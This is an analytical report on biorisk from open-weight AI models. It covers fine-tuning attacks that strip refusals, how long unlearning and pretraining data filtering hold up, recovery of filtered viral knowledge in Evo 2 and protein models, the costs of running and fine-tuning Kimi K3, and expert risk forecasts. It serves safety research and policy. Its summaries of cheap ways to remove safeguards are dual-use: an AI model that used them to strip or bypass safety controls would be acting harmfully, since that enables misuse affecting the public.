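To get past trained refusals, an attacker only has to change how the model responds, which takes far less training than teaching it biology. Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to close to 0% while maintaining its scores on general benchmarks. Many users don't have to do this work themselves, because people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

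Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, for example by simulating attacks during safety training. They tested their defenses in different ways, so the results were hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with published defenses.

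The team tampered with each model in nine ways, from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data to training on harmful examples. For each combination of model and attack, they looked for the training setup that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. They set this limit because an attack can damage the model as well as its safeguards. Without it, one model became more compliant, but its general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would have been much less useful to an attacker.

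Hossain and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models seem no safer. In a preliminary test, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83.

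One of the published defenses lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. The team then applied seven defenses to three models itself, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. With careful tuning, one defense cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack. Against a full-strength attack, the score with that defense was at least 0.82 on all three models. A defense can therefore do well in its creators' own tests and still fail against a more persistent attacker.

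*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple, well-known attacks can get past published defenses.

The harmfulness score doesn't measure whether an answer would work in a laboratory, so a convincing but wrong answer can score high. Hossain and colleagues also tested only defenses based on refusal. Their results are strong evidence that an attacker can remove refusals from an open-weight model, but they provide little evidence about how useful the model's biology advice would then be.

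### Unlearning after training

Most unlearning methods seem to make knowledge harder to reach without erasing it. Unlearning that did erase it should hold up better, because an attacker gains little from a compliant model that no longer knows the answer. Developers often report that their defenses withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues reviewed tests by outside teams and put the limit for the best methods at several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

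In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. It suppressed biology knowledge about as well as data filtering did, but quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the models on unrelated text. The models could hardly have learned the biology from that text, so most of it was probably still in the weights. A company that fine-tuned such a model for ordinary business use could undo the safeguard by accident.

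Unlearning also adds little when a developer has already filtered the training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They applied a common unlearning method to models trained on filtered data, then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. Unlearning raised the amount by only 34% to 47%.

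### Deep Ignorance and data filtering

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data with material related to biological threats removed. Their first filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a long list. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents during the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones. This review took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

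The team tested the models on a public multiple-choice benchmark of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. The original benchmark was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and made a harder version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

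The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of biology text the filters had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier post-training safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had no effect on them. Filtering lasts longer than refusal training or unlearning because an attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than recover information it has already learned.

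Even so, 10,000 steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a single run of this attack would cost about $50. The computing power needed per token grows with model size, so attacking a model 100 times larger would cost roughly $5,000 if it needed the same amount of text. This is only a rough guide, because larger models might need more or less text.

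O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing cost is low and suggest that good training data may be the real obstacle. The benchmark they used and its accompanying text cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much data an attacker would need or how good it must be.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

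A model could get the missing information from a web search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search, which limits how much the model adds. But a novice may not know what to search for or how to use the results. Casper and colleagues expect models that know a field to search it better than models that don't, just as human experts search better than novices, but they knew of no direct test on large models.

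The models in the study were small and not very capable, and they had not been trained as chatbots. The benchmark mostly measures factual recall, so the results don't show how much filtering would lower a score on the VCT, which measures troubleshooting.

### Later evidence on filtering

The most direct challenge to *Deep Ignorance* comes from tests on the study's own models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that an inexpensive change that left a model's answers the same could make the filtered model relearn much faster. After brief fine-tuning, the altered filtered model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% without the change and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it relearn more slowly than the filtered one.

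Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. Their theoretical argument is sound. Two models can contain the same information and still learn at different speeds, so removing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning. The experiments are less decisive because they lasted only about 300 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, and the team ran each one only three times. On questions outside the training set, the filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, at 54% compared with 60%. The original result is best read as a measure of resistance to one set of attacks, rather than a minimum that every attacker would face.

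Other researchers have tried to improve on filtering. Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical text and then, throughout training, regularly pushed the model away from some of the documents they had removed. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level:

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering, with suppression during training |
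|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression's advantage grew with model size. For the largest model, it raised about twentyfold the amount of fine-tuning text needed to recover medical knowledge, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only about one ten-thousandth of the model's original training text. Glarou and Jaggi also measured recovery by how well the model predicted medical text. By the end of the longest attack, the suppressed model did about as well on medical questions as one whose developers had filtered out individual medical words instead of whole documents.

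These amounts are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery. The number of tokens a safeguard "resists" means little without the test used to decide when the knowledge has come back.

Developers can also store sensitive knowledge in a part of the model that they can remove. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained a model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity and other fields. A developer could give vetted users the whole model and everyone else a version without the virology module. Under a small amount of fine-tuning, a model with a module removed resisted recovery of the missing knowledge about as well as a model trained on filtered data, and much better than one put through unlearning. Roland and colleagues expect a more determined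 attacker to recover some of the knowledge. A related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) withstood as many fine-tuning steps as strict filtering.

Filtering may work better on larger models. As Roland and colleagues scaled their models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the filtered subjects and stayed small on the rest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering remains the safer choice as long as safeguards added after training are so weak.

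Light filtering of training data may barely reduce a model's biology abilities. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss still performed about as well on biology as OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction in biology text. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also reports how much the filtering lowered the model's abilities.

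### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

To find out what a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals, fine-tuned it on biology tasks and trained it to use a web browser, using OpenAI's own training methods for the biology and browser training. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills, relevant biology data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

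On OpenAI's internal biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on all the others. It also did much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team that fine-tuned it had created training data for that task.

The fine-tuned model came closer to o3 on SecureBio's external tests, performing about as well on average across four of them, including the VCT. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1, then among the strongest open-weight models, when both had a browser. The paper's summary says that gpt-oss underperformed o3, which fits the internal tests better than the external ones.

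Whether an open-weight rule counts worst-case fine-tuning or only the released version could change a milestone's date. If the fine-tuned model also matched o3 on the VCT alone, the milestone would have been met in August 2025 under the first rule, less than four months after o3's release. Under the second, it could have been met many months later.

The test suited OpenAI's decision about whether to release gpt-oss, and OpenAI's August 5, 2025 summary, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, says the results contributed to that decision. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology, and even the fine-tuned gpt-oss was not clearly better than o3. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those rival models, which probably made gpt-oss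 look more dangerous by comparison than it was. Their conclusion that the release would add only a little to the existing risk was reasonable on this evidence, although OpenAI was judging its own product.

The result doesn't cover the open-weight models of late 2026. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index, and GPT-5 is stronger than o3. A newer model might therefore end up well above o3's level after the same fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of fine-tuning test before release.

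Comparing each new model with those already available can also miss a large total increase over a year or two, because each release may add only a little to the one before. A milestone avoids this problem because its score stays fixed.

### Filtering in biological models

Filtering training data is also the usual safeguard for specialized biological models. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (including animals, plants and fungi) from the DNA sequences used to train the open-weight model. Attackers may find suitable fine-tuning data more easily for such a model than for a chatbot, because many viral sequences are public.

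In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) recovered part of what the filter had removed. They raised the correlation between Evo 2's predictions and the measured effects of mutations in human viruses from 0.03 to 0.16, using about 29 hours of computing on one high-end processor. The new correlation approached that of a model trained without such a filter, though both are weak. What Evo 2 learned about some species carried over easily to others in the same genus, but much less to other genera. A filter that removes only a few species is therefore likely to be especially ineffective.

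*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect from fine-tuning Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became somewhat better at predicting which mutations help an unfamiliar virus escape the immune system. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, while an existing specialized tool scored 0.8. Its predictions of unfamiliar viral sequences also improved, but not significantly more than those of a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria.

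*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a GovAI study by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, is mainly concerned with who can now do this work. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the experiment over a weekend using Anthropic's Claude Code, which never refused. It cost about $760. The fine-tuned model got better at predicting the viruses in its training set, but its improvement on unfamiliar ones was not statistically significant.

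Lukosiute could also draw on published code that the original team had lacked, and what one engineer did in a weekend doesn't show what a complete novice could do. Righetti and colleagues judge the actual risk to be low because other public models already do better than the altered Evo 2. Their result matters more for future models, since it suggests that the difficulty of the programming won't protect a filter from attackers for long.

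Maiwald and colleagues measured more systematically how difficult recovery is. They trained protein models of five sizes on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. In the largest filtered model, though, a single family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the decline in one of the main tests.

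Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, and less for smaller ones. The recovered model became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, which would hardly matter to someone interested only in viruses.

### Which version an open-weight rule should test

A tester can run a milestone's test on the model as released, on a copy without refusals, or on a copy that has had worst-case fine-tuning.

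| Version tested | What a pass shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| As released | Anyone who can run the model can get this performance | Refusals can hide what the model is able to do |
| With refusals removed | Anyone who can run an altered copy can get this performance | The score leaves out abilities that fine-tuning could add or restore |
| After worst-case fine-tuning | A skilled and well-funded group could get this performance | The result depends on the tester's skill, budget and data |

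Testers should at least remove the model's refusals. Doing so takes few resources, other testers can repeat it, and the result resembles the altered copies that people already share. Testers should also check that the process hasn't damaged the model's general ability, as Hossain and colleagues did with their 10% limit. If the human experts could search the web, the model should be able to as well, partly because a model trained on filtered data may do much better when it can look up the missing information.

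Whether to test the released model or an altered version makes little difference on tests that models rarely refuse, such as the VCT. It matters most on tests of more dangerous material, where the released model may refuse so often that it scores close to zero. If the released version passes, there is no need to test an altered one.

If a model's developer filtered its training data or used unlearning, the rule should require fine-tuning up to a stated budget in addition to removing refusals. Such a model might fail the milestone at first but pass it after $100 of fine-tuning. A fixed budget makes the result easier to repeat than an open-ended search for the worst case, and it ties the milestone to a particular kind of attacker.

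Full worst-case fine-tuning is better suited to deciding whether to publish the weights, a step the developer can't undo, than to settling a forecasting question. Few organizations can do it properly, they may have good reasons not to publish the details, and a failure may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. A better method could also show in 2027 that a model released in 2025 had been capable of passing, which would change the milestone's date long after forecasters thought they had settled it.

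## What a downloaded model gives a malicious user

The largest open-weight models are free to download, but the computers needed to run them cost money, so the open-weight rule is only partly right to treat these models as ones that anyone can use. How much this cost protects against misuse depends on whether a malicious user can rent the computers, use someone else's copy or make do with a smaller model.

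### Running a model the size of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, the developer, reports in *Kimi K3* that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, since each token may need a different part of the model. The download is 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot compresses most of the weights to about four bits per parameter. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take 49 cards.

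vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a popular program for running models, reports that K3 barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. With the B200 chip, it needs at least 16. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* concludes that hosting the model yourself "isn't practical for most engineering teams." Fireworks sells hosting, so it has a reason to say this, and a company serving many customers needs far more capacity than one person asking questions.

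That person could rent the chips. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes how Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 the day after Moonshot published the weights. The page is partly an advertisement, but the team did run the model. It used 32 H100 chips, an older type that vLLM's guidance for K3 leaves out. The download took about half an hour, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the team started the software. The 32 chips together cost $64 an hour, so forty hours would cost $2,560, though that price is for spare capacity that Hyperstack can take back at any time.

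One person with some savings and experience managing servers can therefore run K3 by renting hardware. The rental company can check the customer's identity or end the rental, although it may never see the conversations.

### Fine-tuning it

Changing all of K3's weights is much harder than running it. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) report in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that their company, Applied Compute, had to rebuild parts of its training system to do so. One saved copy of the model in training is about 28 terabytes, 18 times the size of the download. Applied Compute also had to fix an error that was silently corrupting the model's output. Once the system worked, the company completed 50 training steps on a coding task within a day.

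A cheaper method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that 12 hours of this training on 64 Nvidia GB300 chips raised K3's score on a mathematics competition from 43.3% to 76.7%. The software was ready the day the weights came out.

Customers can also pay a company to handle the hardware. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* puts the cost of a small adapter run at about $65, for 30 to 60 minutes of training. Fireworks recommends adapters for changing a model's behavior and style, and full fine-tuning for teaching it a new field. This fits the evidence that removing a model's trained refusals is easier than restoring knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. Fireworks tested only harmless puzzles, though. Customers also have to request access to K3 training, so the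 company can turn people away.

Software may lower the hardware cost further. According to its developers, KTransformers can fine-tune DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model on two to four gaming cards with enough ordinary computer memory. K3 is about four times that size, so the same approach would need much more memory.

### Who can use someone else's copy

Most people who use a large open-weight model never download it. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, seven companies already offered the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). For the price of an hour on Hyperstack's 32 chips, a customer could buy more than four million output tokens. A malicious user would therefore rent chips for privacy or to run an altered model, rather than to save money.

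A hosted copy usually keeps its trained refusals. K3's license also gives Moonshot some influence over hosts, since larger hosting businesses need a separate agreement with Moonshot. But the license is a contract, and it won't stop someone willing to break the law.

| Way to use the model | Approximate cost | Who could still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Original K3 from a hosting company | $15 per million tokens of output | The host, by filtering requests or closing the account |
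| K3 on rented chips | $64 an hour | The rental company, if it learns of the misuse |
| An altered copy that someone else hosts | Set by the host | The host, which has chosen to offer it, and its own suppliers |
| A smaller model at home | Under $2,500 for a graphics card | Nobody, once the user has the files |

These routes help to reconcile two claims in the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI: that misuse of the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, and that one person's altered copy can serve many others. The first claim reasonably describes who can alter and run K3 independently, but it stops being true once one of those actors shares access.

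An adapter takes up only megabytes, so it is far easier to share than a new copy of K3, but the recipient still needs the full model and the chips to run it. If somebody hosts the altered model, users need only an internet connection. Hyperstack's setup could handle up to 49 requests at once, which works out to about $1.30 an hour for each simultaneous request at full use.

Intermediaries of this kind already exist for closed models. Anthropic, for example, caught a platform giving life scientists in unsupported regions access to Claude. Nobody has published a count of services that offer altered versions of the largest open-weight models, so the number of people who could use one is unknown. For novices, that number matters more than how many people own suitable servers.

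### When smaller models catch up

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that anyone with one top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run a model as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In a typical case from Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis in July 2025, one point above OpenAI's o1, released nearly eight months earlier.

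This consumer-hardware lag is the time between the best model of any kind and one that matches it and fits on a home computer, so it includes the time open-weight developers need to catch up. Epoch warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers of small models are more likely to train them for particular benchmarks.

Epoch's list of its work on open-weight models has no newer version of the estimate. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a community article from May 2026, is the closest thing to an update. It tracks the best open-weight model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. On the same firm's index, the top score at that memory size rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. Qwen3.6 27B, which needs only 15 gigabytes, scored 46. It beat gpt-oss-120b by 13 points with about a quarter of the memory.

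Those figures show fast progress, but they don't show how far the laptop models lag behind closed ones, because the article doesn't compare the two. The scores also come from full-size versions. By the article's estimate, the compressed versions that run on a laptop typically lose one to three points, and sometimes slightly more.

In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one gaming card in late 2027. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from December 2025, so the lag would be about two years, twice the top of Epoch's range. Osman calls his forecast conservative, so it could happen sooner.

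Models that run on home computers may take longer to catch up in biology than in general use. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are already good enough for most of what a personal assistant does, but finds a substantial gap in open-ended scientific reasoning and in tasks that need deep knowledge of the world. Troubleshooting a virology experiment requires both. Testers could measure the gap in virology by running the Virology Capabilities Test on the best models that fit on one graphics card.

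### Release can take several steps

The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 during the eleven days between its launch as a service and the release of its weights. They published results on July 23, four days before the weights came out, but tested only cybersecurity, and had to limit even those tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the cyberattacks in the tests.

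In August, Z.AI delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights as part of its safety plan. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners had access.

Customers could use GLM-5.3 while its weights were private, through subscriptions starting at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay in releasing the weights therefore mainly kept people from altering the model or running it without supervision. Z.AI also published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which people had already been using under the name Ox Alpha. A question about "GLM-5.3" could resolve on the wrong date if it didn't specify which model counted.

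Two weeks is enough time to run a biology test and warn officials, but probably not enough to do much about the result. Laboratories and DNA-synthesis companies would need much longer to change how they work.

### If leading developers stop publishing weights

If Moonshot had kept K3 as a paid service, an open-weight milestone would have stayed unmet, even though anyone with an account could have used a model that refuses less than its American rivals. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* predicted that it would accept many requests that Claude Fable 5 refuses. The unmet milestone would correctly reflect Moonshot's continued ability to add filters or withdraw the model. But a forecaster would be wrong to infer that access had not changed, and the deployment rule would register the change.

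It is hard to predict whether developers will stop publishing weights. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, argues that Chinese companies first published theirs because they needed users, attention and feedback. Those reasons weaken as a company succeeds. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions. K3's license is also stricter than Kimi K2's, which only required large businesses to display the model's name.

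Other signs point toward continued openness. In July 2026, Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open-source development, and Alibaba, which had historically kept its largest models closed, announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Interconnects expects open models to cross every important capability threshold eventually, regardless of the law. That is plausible over many years, but most forecasting questions have a deadline, and it may not happen by then.

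A forecaster should therefore estimate separately whether anyone will publish a good enough model and how long that would take. If there is a 30% chance that nobody publishes one before the deadline, the chance of meeting the milestone is at most 70%, however short past lags have been.

### Four dates a question writer could use

For Kimi K3, three of the possible dates fell within eleven days, and the fourth could be a year or more away.

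| Event | Date for Kimi K3 | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | July 16, 2026 | Customers can use the model through Moonshot's service |
| Download | July 27, 2026 | Anyone can copy and alter the weights, and Moonshot can't recall them |
| First copy hosted by another company | July 27, 2026 | People without suitable hardware can use a copy outside Moonshot's service |
| Equal performance on ordinary hardware | Probably 2027 or later | People can use a model this capable at home, with no company involved |

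The last date is an estimate. If K3 counts as a frontier model, Epoch's range points to the first half of 2027, but Osman forecasts that the weaker GLM-5.2 will reach that point only in late 2027.

The date the weights become available to download is the best default for an open-weight milestone, because it marks a lasting change and anyone can check it. The announcement date is too early, since the weights may never be released. The date of the first hosted copy matters more for novices, but for a popular model it may be the same day. *How far behind are open models* notes that hosted copies can also perform worse than the original, so a tester would have to run the milestone's test on the hosted version.

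A question about lone attackers who avoid online services should use the ordinary-hardware date. *OpenJarvis* (2026) includes both a $1,000 desktop and an $8,900 workstation card among machines for personal AI, and these can run very different models, so the question would need to set a maximum price and a minimum speed. The tester should also score the compressed version that fits on the machine, since published results usually describe the full model.

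## From milestone to risk: expert forecasts and how to word the criterion

A milestone's date marks when the risk of an epidemic may have changed, but a forecaster also needs to know how much it changed and how much of the change depends on who can use the model. The most direct estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, in which the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%.

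### What the experts forecast

That baseline forecast was for 2028. The institute then described thirteen capabilities AI models might have. For each, it asked for a new forecast assuming that models had achieved the relevant test result in the first quarter of 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's memo summarizing the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, defines the virology condition as "AI matching the performance of the top team of experts" on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5% if AI met that condition. Some of the other capabilities led to similar increases.

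For its questions about protective measures, the institute used a laboratory capability instead. It asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesize living influenza virus.

| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
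| The same, with all the protective measures in place | 0.4% |

The last figure depends on three measures: frontier models would have to be "proprietary (closed weights)," developers would have safeguards against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they removed about nine-tenths of the increase. They also brought the risk close to the baseline in the scenario where AI enabled 10% of non-experts.

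The memo's list of key findings covers only jailbreak protection and DNA screening, although the fuller description includes closed weights. Anyone who quotes the 0.4% figure should include all three measures, because jailbreak protection does little once users can download and retrain the model. The figure also can't show how much of the drop comes from keeping weights closed, because DNA screening would hinder an attacker whichever model they used.

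The virology condition doesn't specify whether the model that matches the experts is open-weight or closed. An expert who pictured a free download would presumably give a higher number than one who pictured a well-guarded product, and the median combines their forecasts regardless of which they pictured. The experts also forecast slightly higher risk if a model succeeds on a written test than if half of non-experts actually make influenza, even though the second is much closer to the harm. The estimates are probably too rough for that difference of a quarter of a percentage point to mean anything.

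Most of the experts expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 had met the virology condition by April 2025. The institute considers it likely that models have also met a second condition, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

Taken literally, the study therefore implies that the experts should now put the risk for 2028 at 1.5%. But a conditional forecast also reflects what else the experts expected to be true if AI advanced so quickly. They may have imagined models that were better at everything, including planning an attack, not only at troubleshooting virology. The model that met the condition was also closed.

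Luca Righetti's 2025 GovAI report on bioterrorism used a model to estimate an increase of roughly the same size. He estimated how many people have the relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would try, how often they would be stopped, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. He then asked what would change if a trial showed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesize influenza, and if AI could also help produce satisfactory attack plans. In his model, without further protective measures, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

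Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower medians, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run GovAI's survey, so agreement with the institute's estimates is weaker evidence than agreement with an independent group's would be. Righetti's 90% range for the risk after such an advance is 0.15% to 13%, so the true risk could be no higher than his central estimate of today's risk, or many times higher.

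### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested whether models help novices with laboratory work. In mid-2025 it gave 153 people eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several current AI models. Some of the models had their biosecurity safeguards removed for the experiment.

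The three most important tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing adeno-associated virus, which researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. All three were completed by 6.6% of participants with only the internet and 5.2% of those who also had AI.

Those percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could not have detected a modest benefit from AI, though it is evidence against a large one. Refusals probably don't explain the result, since some of the models had no biosecurity safeguards.

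Novices did much better on written tests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, those using AI models from the same period scored above the expert average on the VCT. Zhang and colleagues warn that a general-purpose model can now supply the expertise that used to be a natural barrier to dangerous experiments. The trial suggests that in 2025 this was true of written answers but not yet of lab work.

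Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The panel consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
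| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, though there were only 17 of them. They greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed even without AI. This is a reason for some caution about the earlier study's 1.5%, the median forecast of experts in biology and biosecurity. But accuracy on the trial made only a small difference to views on epidemics. The panel's median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, while the 15 people who predicted the trial best gave 0.18%.

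Three months later, 65 panelists took a second survey after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The new panel's 0.3% forecast from before the trial results shows no sign that a closed model's score on a written test had raised perceived risk fivefold. Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, months after o3 had matched the top virology team. If meeting that milestone had raised the risk as much as the first study's experts said it would, the forecast should have been closer to 1.5%. But the two studies asked different people, and some of the new panel may not have known about the o3 result.

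The panel expected a strong laboratory result to matter more. Parry and colleagues asked its members to suppose that a 2026 repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. The median forecast of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it rose to 1.3%, almost the same as the first study's 1.25% for a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza.

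The panel did not expect such a result soon. Its median forecast for the group with AI was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress on the VCT but expected success in the laboratory too soon, so it is hard to say whether these forecasts are more likely to be too low or too high.

A laboratory trial would make a better milestone than a written test because its tasks are much closer to what an attacker would have to do, but it is also slow and expensive. By the time a team has recruited participants, run the trial for eight weeks and analyzed the results, developers will have released better models. A question based on a trial should name the models participants can use and state whether their safeguards are on. Otherwise, a poor result could mean either that the models were not good enough or that they refused to help.

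### Which models an attacker might use

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack involving AI may occur. Casper predicted in an interview that such an attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*).

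If he is right, a well-guarded closed model that reaches a milestone is an early warning rather than a likely source of the attack. Forecasters would have to watch both downloadable models and the closed products with the weakest safeguards.

The prediction is hard to falsify, though, because almost anyone would describe a closed model's safeguards as poor after they had failed to prevent an attack. To test it, someone would have to define "poorly safeguarded" in advance, for example as refusing fewer than half of the hazardous prompts in a named benchmark.

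Casper's definition of a major event also covers far more than epidemics. It includes any AI-enabled terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's question sets a death toll 2,000 times higher than Casper's 50. A cyberattack could therefore prove Casper right without giving any evidence about which models might help someone start an epidemic.

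### What the lag does to a risk estimate

A simple calculation shows how much it matters if a forecaster counts a closed model's milestone as though everyone had gained the capability that day. It uses four quantities:

- *b* is the yearly risk before any model has the capability.
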